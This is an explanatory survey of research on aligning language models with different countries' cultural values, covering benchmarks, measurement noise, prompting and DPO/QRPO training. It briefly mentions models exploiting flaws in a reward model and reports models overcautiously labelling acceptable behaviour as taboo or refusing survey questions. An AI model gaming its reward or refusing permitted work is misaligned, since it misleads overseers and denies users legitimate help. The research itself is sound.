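The dimensions in the *PLURAL* test come from GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a research project that surveyed 17,370 middle managers in 62 societies and published its framework in 2004. It describes a society by nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Performance orientation | The society encourages and rewards improvement and excellence |
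| Power distance | People expect and accept that power sits at the top |
| Institutional collectivism | Institutions reward sharing resources and acting together |
| In-group collectivism | People are proud of their families or organisations and loyal to them |
| Gender egalitarianism | The society plays down gender roles and promotes equality |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People rely on norms, rituals and bureaucracy to avoid uncertainty |
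| Assertiveness | People are tough, dominant and aggressive with one another |
| Future orientation | People plan, invest and put off gratification |
| Humane orientation | The society rewards fairness, generosity and kindness |

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned the framework into a test for language models and used it to compare four Chinese models with four American ones. They had found that asking a model directly about its values was of little use. ChatGPT replied that it was a machine learning model and had no personal values. But a model that gives this reply still has to recommend something when a user brings it a problem, so the test includes 900 open-ended dilemmas, 100 for each dimension. A dilemma might be whether a manager should give bonuses by merit or share them equally. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 7 using written criteria for that dimension.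 A high score for performance orientation, for example, means that the answer leans towards that value, not that it is correct.

Open-ended dilemmas are closer to what people ask an assistant, but the resulting scores are only loosely comparable with human ones. The society's score comes from managers' answers to a questionnaire, while the model's comes from a judge rating its advice, so a 5 may not mean the same thing on both. The sample of managers also excludes most of a country's people, including pensioners, farmers and the unemployed, and their answers are more than twenty years old. The test is therefore better at showing whether a model has moved towards a country's values than at measuring exactly how far it is from them.

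### The Western tilt

The first large comparisons found that models resembled rich Western societies. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that the gaps Durmus's team measured between models and countries persisted even when the team told a model to represent a particular country. In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and found that they clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map has two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression, based on ten survey questions about subjects such as trust, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified.

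Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and a map of 88 countries from the Integrated Values Survey. All ten models they could place, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. They could not place the Arabic model AceGPT because it refused to answer some questions, including the one on national pride.

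Researchers can also ask a model what other people think, which tests its knowledge of a society more than its own leanings. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, had 20 models judge how acceptable people in each of 55 countries find 19 kinds of behaviour. They then correlated each model's scores with those from the World Values Survey. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.90. The average across all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. A correlation ignores constant errors, so a model that judged every behaviour a little too acceptable everywhere could still score 1.

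*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still default to a single Western-leaning set of values when the prompt doesn't specify a culture. But that study and Nguyen and Ahmad's both used only English questions. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that this Western tilt may come as much from the usual test, which places answers to ten English questions on a two-dimensional map, as from the training data.

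### Regional models

Many countries are paying for models trained on their own languages, partly in the hope that the models will also pick up local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models built for India and six global ones. When the questions were in English and did not mention a country, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models was.

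The researchers then took 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they measured how similar the model's spread of answers was to each country's, on a scale where 1 means identical, and subtracted one similarity from the other:

tilt = similarity to India − similarity to the United States

Suppose a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, so the tilt is −0.1. If the two countries' own answers have a similarity of 0.5, the largest possible tilt is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a tilt of −0.1 means the model leans 20 percent of the way towards the United States. On this adjusted measure, no model leaned towards India by a statistically significant amount. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that had come closest to India on the map, leaned 22 percent towards the United States, more than Mistral 3.1, the global model its developers started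 from. Asking the questions in Hindi made little difference.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Thirty percent of Indians called it very good and 17 percent very bad, while 4 percent of Americans called it very good and 63 percent very bad. Sarvam-M assigned a 98 percent probability to "very bad", so it was closer to the Americans but far more one-sided than they were. People don't always want an assistant to share their opinions, so someone still has to decide whether this difference is a fault.

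Gaps in knowledge are harder to defend. Every model, Indian or global, did better on questions about American customs than on those about Indian ones. Sarvam-M answered 79 percent of the Indian questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for Mistral 3.1, so its extra training produced no measurable gain in knowledge of India on this test. Agarwal and colleagues blame the gaps on a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, above all in pretraining data.

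They also recruited 115 Indians to write short pieces, including essays on a favourite food and festival. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or made it present India as exotic, as if for a foreign reader. This supports the survey results with evidence that doesn't depend on asking a model for its opinion.

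### Knowing a taboo and breaking it

A model can have the right information about a society and still fail to use it. In China, a green hat suggests that a man's wife is unfaithful. A model may explain this when asked, but fail to mention it when helping a user write a card to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, built a test called CulShield to measure this gap. It covers 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. The researchers collected them from websites, and kept a taboo only if it came from an authoritative source or if at least two statements agreed. They then wrote three sets of questions in English, Chinese and Spanish:

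- 6,889 direct questions, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat
- 4,415 "traps", ordinary requests that lead towards breaking a taboo without mentioning it
- 4,547 questions about harmless behaviour, such as giving a green hat to a Saudi, to catch models that are too cautious

Models gave offensive answers to between 64 and 92 percent of the traps, depending on the model and the language. With English questions, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but broke it in 68 percent of cases, and recognised and respected it in 27 percent. Models also did worse on cultures close to the language of the question, so they may be more likely to break a Chinese taboo when the user writes in Chinese.

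The researchers deliberately chose trap questions, so these rates don't show how often models cause offence in daily use. Another model marked the answers, though it agreed well with human markers. But the gap is large enough that a quiz about customs can't establish that a model will respect them.

Training on the traps cut the rate of offensive answers from 67.5 to 22 percent for one small model, Qwen3-8B, but its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6 to 69 percent because it began to label acceptable things as taboo. Adding examples based on the World Values Survey to the training made the model less overcautious.

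### Whether more capable models fit better

A stronger model has usually learned more about every country, so one might expect it to fit each country's values better. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It had the model imagine surveying several random people on a topic, rather than give its own opinion, and compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share in the World Values Survey. The prompts named no country, but a prompt in Danish should produce something like Danish opinion.

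They compared Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with three successive OpenAI models. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. In Dutch, the match got worse as language skills improved, and in Danish and Portuguese there was no clear relationship. Even the best matches were weak, with correlations of around 0.4. The researchers suggest that better language skills may help only up to a point, after which other things matter more, such as how a company trains its product.

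Models that gave similar answers when asked again matched the surveys more closely, and this consistency predicted the match better than language ability did. All the models were less consistent than samples of real people. Five of the six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

Later tests also found no consistent advantage for larger or stronger models. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising hate speech and threats. The larger model did better in Arabic but worse in Bengali. On CulShield, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, was the least likely to object to harmless behaviour. However, it failed on 87 percent of the English traps, compared with 67 percent for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, a model's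 size had no clear relationship with its position.

Extra reasoning does not reliably help either. *CultureScope* (2025) tested knowledge of Spanish and Chinese culture and found that reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, the reasoning model o1-mini ranked last of 20 models on the World Values Survey, though it did well on a second survey with fewer topics. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions written in 11 language groups and found that models can perform well across languages in general but still have weak knowledge of the cultures. The models were often confident in their wrong answers about unfamiliar material, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

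On this evidence, more capable models do not reliably have values closer to a society's. They often know more, and the best can describe many countries' moral views quite accurately when asked, but giving advice that fits those views is a different task. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Scores that change with the question

A more basic objection is that these tests may not measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between countries was 0.114, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could make a model look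 closer to Japan or to Brazil by reversing the order of the options.

Leaving out an option can have an even larger effect. Khan and colleagues retested the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When the model could say it had no preference, it did so for every pair of countries. A ranking appeared again when they removed that option.

They also questioned whether a few dimensions can represent a whole culture. They grouped countries by one or two of six cultural dimensions and compared the result with a grouping based on all six. The two groupings agreed little better than chance, both for real countries and for models' imitations of them. So a model that matches a society on family duty may still be far from it on other values.

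Nguyen and Ahmad offer a way to measure the problem. For each model and question, they compare the noise in the answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much answers vary when researchers repeat the same question, the second how much they vary with the wording, and the third how much the average answers vary between models. If these are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.2 points, the ratio is 1.25, so the noise is larger than the differences between models.

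The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality can be justified in 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions. Refusals also make measurement harder, because safety training makes some models decline the questions on which countries differ most.

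This ratio is limited because it compares models with one another, not with countries. If all models gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, though all of them might be far from public opinion in Nigeria. A claim that models as a group lean towards self-expression is therefore better supported than a claim that one model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

### Better tests

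Some of the instability comes from careless testing, and researchers can reduce it. *Fluent but Foreign* presented the opinion questions with the options in every possible order, up to 24 per question, and averaged the results. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing a margin of error with every position, leaving out questions where noise exceeds signal, and fixing the instructions in advance. Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless, but they likewise want researchers to register their methods before they start, so that nobody can pick the wording that gives the most striking result.

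Open-ended tests such as LLM-GLOBE have no answer options, so option order can't affect their results, but other features of the test's design still can. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Even in this more realistic task, the models' preferences shifted when they had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating. An open-ended test also depends on its judge, which may have a cultural bias too.

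Another reply is that people's priorities also change with the situation, so a good test should find some of this variation. Yao and colleagues built their dataset, Re³Culture, around this idea. Participants from the four Asian communities chose situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from others. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote the answer they thought right, and listed responses to avoid. They did this both for their own views and for what they believed their community expected.

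The questionnaires predicted these priorities weakly, putting pairs of values in the right order only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average, participants put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, and self-direction well above conformity in choices about their own lives. A model that did the same would be following the community, even though it would look inconsistent on a questionnaire. But if a model changed its answer because someone had reversed the options, that change would not reflect the community's values. Tests therefore need to vary the situation and the wording separately.

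The researchers also found that asking people which of two answers they prefer is a poor way to measure values. In an existing collection of conversations on values and controversial subjects, only 11 percent of users' explanations mentioned agreement with their values, while 56 percent mentioned helpfulness. If the woman's neighbours preferred one model's advice about her father, they might just have found it clearer. Asking them directly which considerations should come first is better.

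Re³Culture is a better target than a questionnaire, but it covers only four communities, so a government elsewhere would have to collect its own data. Its samples also do not exactly match national populations, and a language model screened the situations before participants saw them.

### Differences within a country

A model can match a country as a whole and still be wrong about each half of it, as the earlier example of people over and under fifty showed. Such divisions are common. In Re³Culture, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 on one scale of values, nearly as much as the 0.354 between cultures.

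Models represent some groups within a society better than others. When Yao and colleagues had models imitate members of each community, the results tended to be closer to adults under 45 than to older people. In Singapore, the results fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The results also resembled what people believed their community expected more than what they valued themselves. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models' attitudes to health were closer to those of internet users and people with more education and income. People who write little online leave little text for a model to learn from, and a model could misrepresent them even while its national score improved.

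Comparing whole distributions shows some differences that averages hide. The Wasserstein distance, which Jo used for American opinion surveys, measures how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a public answers 1 and half answers 7, while a model always answers 4, the averages are identical, but the distance is 3 because every answer has to move three points. The distance doesn't show which people are on each side. For that, a tester has to calculate the error for each group separately and report the worst one beside the average, with a margin of error that accounts for the small number of people surveyed in each group.

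## Steering a model by instructions and training

A developer who has measured how far a model's values are from a society's can try to bring them closer. The method that takes the fewest resources is to tell the model, in its instructions, which country the user comes from or what people there value. Training on preference data takes more resources and changes the model itself.

### Naming the country

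Suppose the woman deciding whether to give up her job for her father begins her question with "I am from India". *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a line like this changes a model's answers. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. One version of each question used the local language and named no country. In another, the user said which country they were from. A third told the model to answer as if it came from that country, and a fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

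The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the country's survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's approximate distance when it answered in English with no country named, and how much each version reduced that distance. A negative number means the model moved further away.

| Model | Starting distance | Local language only | "I am from India" | "Answer as if you are from India" | "How would someone from India answer?" |
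|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Stating the user's country reduced the distance by about a tenth at best. Asking for a forecast worked better for three of the four models. It reduced the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, although Gemini gave no usable answer to a fifth of the forecasting questions. Some distance would remain under any prompt, because the model's single answer cannot match the range of answers the public gives. If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, every possible answer has a distance of 0.5.

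So the models contain more information about a country than they use when someone from that country asks them a question. This may be the right behaviour, since a woman who mentions that she is from India has not asked what most Indians would do and may be writing because she disagrees with them.

The models' information about countries is also fairly coarse. Forecasts improved most on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose survey answers differ clearly from the models' usual ones. They improved much less on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. For Britain, Canada and the United States, where only small adjustments were needed, Qwen's forecasts were worse than its ordinary answers.

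Earlier tests had similarly mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country brought seven of eight models closer overall to six countries, but the models still fitted the United States best and did worse than expected on France. The effect also depended on the prompt's language in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), where naming the United States or China reduced the models' distance from the named country by 18.7 percent in English but only 4.9 percent in Chinese.

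The language of a prompt can also change a model's advice in ways nobody requested. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated the same signs of depression as more severe when they were described in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual user could therefore get different health advice by switching languages, so developers need to test an instruction in every language their users write in.

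### More detailed instructions

A developer can also put a country's statistics in the system prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before training it for five countries. They gave it the country's scores on the nine GLOBE dimensions, with an explanation of each, and graded its advice against the same scores. The model still often did no better than with no cultural information. Naming the user's country reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which was not statistically significant in any of the five countries. To use the scores, a model has to work out what a score for uncertainty avoidance implies for a particular family or workplace, and larger models may well be better at this.

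Software can also search for a better instruction. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* used DSPy, a tool that proposes new wordings, tests them and keeps those that bring the model's survey answers closest to a country's. Across five open-weight models, the resulting prompts usually did better than "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. But the target was a position on the cultural map, which depends on only ten questions. A model whose prompt gets those ten right could still give poor advice on everything else, much as a language model can score well by exploiting flaws in a reward model.

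Instructions do have the advantage that anyone with access can read them. A ministry can read a tutoring app's instructions about the country's pupils and ask for a change the same day. It can't inspect the effects of training as directly.

### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

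L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected answer.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a copy of the model from before this training.
- β controls how far the model moves from that copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
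- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose x is the woman's question, the preferred answer advises her to move home, and the rejected one advises her to keep her job and pay for a carer. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

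Suppose that after some training the logarithm of the ratio is 4 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 55 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 400 times less probable. In absolute terms these changes are small, because the exact wording of any long answer has a tiny probability to begin with. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31. As the loss on a pair falls, that pair influences training less, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

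Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, explain why this works without a reward model. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the model that earns the highest reward after a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For the ideal model π*, the reward R of an answer must satisfy

R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the request, which has too many terms to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the difference between the rewards into the formula that reward models use to predict which answer a person will prefer. The language model's own probabilities then replace the reward model.

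Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. If the two logarithms were −5 and −15, the loss would again be 0.31, but the preferred answer would be about 150 times less probable than before. Matrenok and colleagues note that DPO often makes both answers less probable, and the model drifts towards answers that were not in the data. A model trained on the preferences of a country's people could therefore give answers that none of them chose.

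### Turning a survey into training pairs

DPO needs thousands of preference pairs that reflect a country's values, and few countries have them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generated pairs from the Integrated Values Survey. Their dataset, PLURAL, covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each, chosen to match the country's population in sex, age and education. An estimate of a country's opinion based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

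The survey's questions fall into 59 groups. The researchers wanted only those about what people ought to do or which goals are worth pursuing, so they left out perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and basic beliefs or personal practices, such as belief in God or how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on about 80 percent of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had labelled as about what people ought to do, and added six more after a second look, for a total of 41.

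For each respondent and each group of questions, the researchers gave a language model the person's answers and details such as age, sex and education. The model wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with a preferred answer that fitted the person's survey responses and a rejected answer that argued for something else. The researchers instructed it to take sides. A model then expanded the short answers into replies like those an assistant would give. The researchers switched at random between models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to reduce the influence of any one of them. They report about 500,000 triplets, each with a request and two answers, though five for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would come to 410,000.

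One triplet is based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties. A factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer is not to join, because she could lose her job, but to report the danger through official channels. The rejected answer is that workers who act together can force the company to make the factory safe. In another triplet, based on an Indian man over sixty, a rice farmer wonders whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred answer is to switch, for the sake of the village and later generations.

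The researchers checked how well this process preserved differences between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the original survey answers and 78 percent of the time using the generated pairs, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The researchers also read 50 triplets and found that 98 percent were faithful to the survey responses. Some details were odd, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

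The process also preserves views that a developer may not want to teach. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, the preferred answer defends that position. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept these views and left others to decide what to do with them. Developers would have to decide this before training a public assistant on PLURAL.

### How well the trained models did

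The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using about 18,000 preference pairs per country. On the 900 GLOBE dilemmas, the trained models had a lower mean absolute error than the original model. The reduction ranged from 15.7 percent for Japan to 27.7 percent for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. Training worked better than either kind of prompt.

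To test whether the survey itself made a difference, the researchers generated Indian data from invented personas instead of the survey. With about 5,000 pairs each, the persona data reduced the error by 7 percent and the survey data by 18 percent. The method also reduced the error of two Qwen models, which were tested only for Brazil, but by just 6 to 7 percent.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models that wrote the training data, also scored the dilemmas. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one came from the same company as GPT-5 Mini, and the other from the same family as another of the three. The judgements of people who live in the countries therefore carry more weight. The researchers recruited 176 evaluators, of whom 104 in India, Brazil and Japan compared the trained models with the original, and 72 in India and Brazil compared them with a model trained on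 real people's preferences.

Evaluators saw two answers to a dilemma and chose the one more typical of values in their country. In India and Japan, the probability that they chose the trained model's answer over the original model's was a little over 70 percent. In Brazil it was 58 percent, not significantly better than chance.

The evaluators judged what is typical, not what is right. One Japanese evaluator explained that Japanese society stresses harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The evaluators also picked which answer was closer to their own values, but the paper omits those results because the samples were too small to represent a country. The published figures therefore can't establish that people would prefer the trained model's advice.

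The figures also don't measure how much difference users would notice. The researchers chose 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, which made the comparison easier but probably exaggerated the contrast people would find in daily use. Most of the evaluators were young men. In India, 52 of the 68 were under thirty, but they were judging what is typical of the whole country.

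More seriously, the trained models ended up close to one another. On average, two of the five countries differ by 0.494 points per dimension, but two of the trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18 percent as much. A model trained for Japan may therefore give much the same advice as one trained for Zimbabwe. Much of the improvement could have come from a single shift, shared by all five models, away from the original model's tendencies. Scoring each model against every country's profile would help to settle this. Training on the preferred answers alone, as ordinary examples, kept up to 30 percent of the variation between countries, so DPO seems to cause part of the loss.

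### How Apertus learned its charter

Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed the Swiss model Apertus, started from a written charter and had another model judge how well answers to controversial requests followed it. They first separated about 73,000 controversial requests from about 381,000 ordinary ones. An existing reward model scored answers to the ordinary requests. For each controversial request, they collected ten answers from Apertus, plus answers from five Llama and Qwen models writing as various personas, including one based on the charter.

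The judge received the full charter, the request and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. Its instructions told it to reply with only a number. The developers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a 6, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8 would give a score of 7.2. The judge also compared the five highest-scoring answers directly, to rank them more accurately.

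Training used quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), the method that Matrenok and colleagues developed. It replaces an answer's score with its rank among the model's own answers:

R_q(x, y) = the share of reference answers to x that score no higher than y

For Apertus, the reference answers were ten that the model had generated itself. Suppose they score 3.1, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 6.8, 7.1 and 7.9. Another model's answer scoring 7.2 is at least as good as nine of them, so its quantile reward is 0.9. An answer scoring 5.6 gets a reward of 0.5.

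Training then tries to reduce this loss:

L = ( R_q(x, y) − β log Z_q − β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )²

Z_q = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

Z_q plays the same role as the sum that nobody can compute in ordinary reinforcement learning. It has an exact formula because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores were. QRPO can therefore learn from single answers without needing pairs.

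With β = 0.1, β log Z_q is about 0.77. For the answer with a reward of 0.9, the loss is zero when β times the logarithm of the ratio equals 0.9 − 0.77 = 0.13, which makes the answer about 3.7 times as probable as it was before training. For the answer with a reward of 0.5, the target is about one fifteenth of its earlier probability. Apertus was trained with a smaller β, averaging about 0.03 after adjustment for answer length. At that value, only answers with a reward of 0.9 or more become more probable.

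QRPO gives each answer its own target, so it doesn't reward a model for making a good answer less probable just because a bad answer's probability falls further. In tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter version.

A drawback of using ranks is that an answer's reward depends on what else Apertus would have written. If all ten of its answers handled a Swiss referendum badly, the least bad would still receive a reward of 1. Including answers from other models in training helps, but only if one of those models can write a better answer.

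### A Chinese judge for a Swiss charter

The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also classified requests as controversial or ordinary and generated some of the answers it later scored. The developers tested methods of sorting requests against human volunteers' judgements, and the best method matched those judgements 73 percent of the time. This is reasonable for a vague category, since any two volunteers agreed only 66 percent of the time. Still, the charter did not apply to requests that Qwen wrongly classified as ordinary.

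Apertus does not necessarily have Chinese values, because the judge worked from a Swiss text and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's outlook. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by country. The Chinese models on Nguyen and Ahmad's cultural map were also in the same half as the Western ones.

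The more likely problem is that the judge's own tendencies determine how it rates answers where the charter is not specific. Suppose a user asks about Taiwan, or whether Switzerland should join a military alliance. The charter calls for balance and respect, but it doesn't define a balanced answer to either question. If Qwen's training had led it to rate cautious answers highly on one of these subjects, Apertus could learn to be cautious too. A Swiss reader who had approved every line of the charter would have no way to notice, because the text would be unchanged.

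The developers' published check could not have detected this. They had Qwen make a good answer progressively worse, then tested whether its scores fell too. This shows that the judge can tell good writing from bad, but not that its scores would match Swiss people's judgments of two competent answers with different views. The developers had numbered the charter's clauses so that a judge could refer to them, but this judge gave only a score, leaving no record of which clause it had relied on. Liao and colleagues found that judges tend to become more lenient as rules multiply, and this one had to apply the whole charter at once.

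A better check would ask Swiss residents, including speakers of each national language, to choose the answer they prefer from each of a few hundred pairs on divisive questions. It would then test whether Qwen and a judge from another country chose the same answers. Outsiders could run this test themselves because Qwen is open-weight, but they could not run it with a commercial judge that its owner had since changed or withdrawn.

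### Asking real people to choose

Models wrote all the answers in PLURAL, and for Apertus a model also scored them. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, instead records the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 models and compared the models' answers. More than 40 percent of the participants came from the United States and Britain. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, far too few to train a model for any of those countries. Only about 1 percent of the comparisons were in a language other than English.

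Recruiting more people would not have been enough, because the answers they had to choose from were too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, nobody can choose a religious one, and the model will never learn that some people wanted it.

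Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using model-written answers curated to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also collected answers from 21 leading models they had chosen, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These answers covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model independently produced four answers, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time.

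When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. In a further experiment, they used PRISM's requests to retrain models towards particular values. Models retrained with the original answers did little better than chance against the versions they started from, while those retrained with the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. An AI judge picked the preferred answers in that experiment, so the results show what models can learn from varied choices, not what real people chose.

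Zhang and colleagues then used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons, which can help a developer tell a difference in values from a preference for clearer writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can also see where people disagree.

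PLURAL did better than Community Alignment when Agarwal and colleagues compared them. Training on Community Alignment reduced the error moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though it supplied about three times as many Indian pairs as PLURAL and nearly twice as many Brazilian ones. Indian evaluators also found the PLURAL model more typical of their country, while Brazilians had no clear preference. But the test measured closeness to a national average, which is what PLURAL's training aimed for. Community Alignment records what individuals want from an assistant, and many of them may not want their country's typical opinion. For a country that has survey data but no annotators, PLURAL is the practical choice. A country that can afford both could use the survey to decide which values the answers should cover, then have people choose among those answers.

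Feedback from real people can also reduce a narrower fault, answers that insult or misrepresent a culture. People can agree much more easily that an answer insults Bengalis than on how a Bengali family should divide its duties. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) trained small models to avoid such insults and misrepresentations, using preferences from annotators of several cultures. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers fell from 72 to 3 percent.

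Small countries may also benefit from sharing a model. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, who had only 203 training questions from Sri Lanka, compared an add-on trained only on Sri Lankan data with one trained on Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan data together. The shared add-on scored 87.3 percent on the Sri Lankan questions, and the separate one scored 83.4 percent. The questions had fixed answers, so the result may not hold for open-ended advice.

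### Consulting several community models

Feng and colleagues proposed Modular Pluralism in 2024 as an alternative to fitting everyone into one model. The system pairs a general language model with several smaller ones, each trained to represent a community. The community models answer first, and the general model then combines their answers. To match a whole population, the system weights each community by its size.

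Suppose 60 percent of a country belongs to a community whose model assigns an 80 percent probability to the answer that the woman should move home, and the other 40 percent belongs to a community whose model assigns that answer 20 percent. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. This average still hides the difference between the communities, but the developer can examine each community's model separately and retrain one without changing the others.

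Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. If half of the smaller community would actually advise her to move home, the correct figure is 68 percent, and nothing in the system would reveal the mistake. Someone also has to decide which communities get a model. If a woman belongs to two of them, or has left the one she grew up in, neither model would represent her position. Running several models for each question also costs more, which matters most to the countries with the least money for it.

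### Stereotypes, lost skills and limited carry-over

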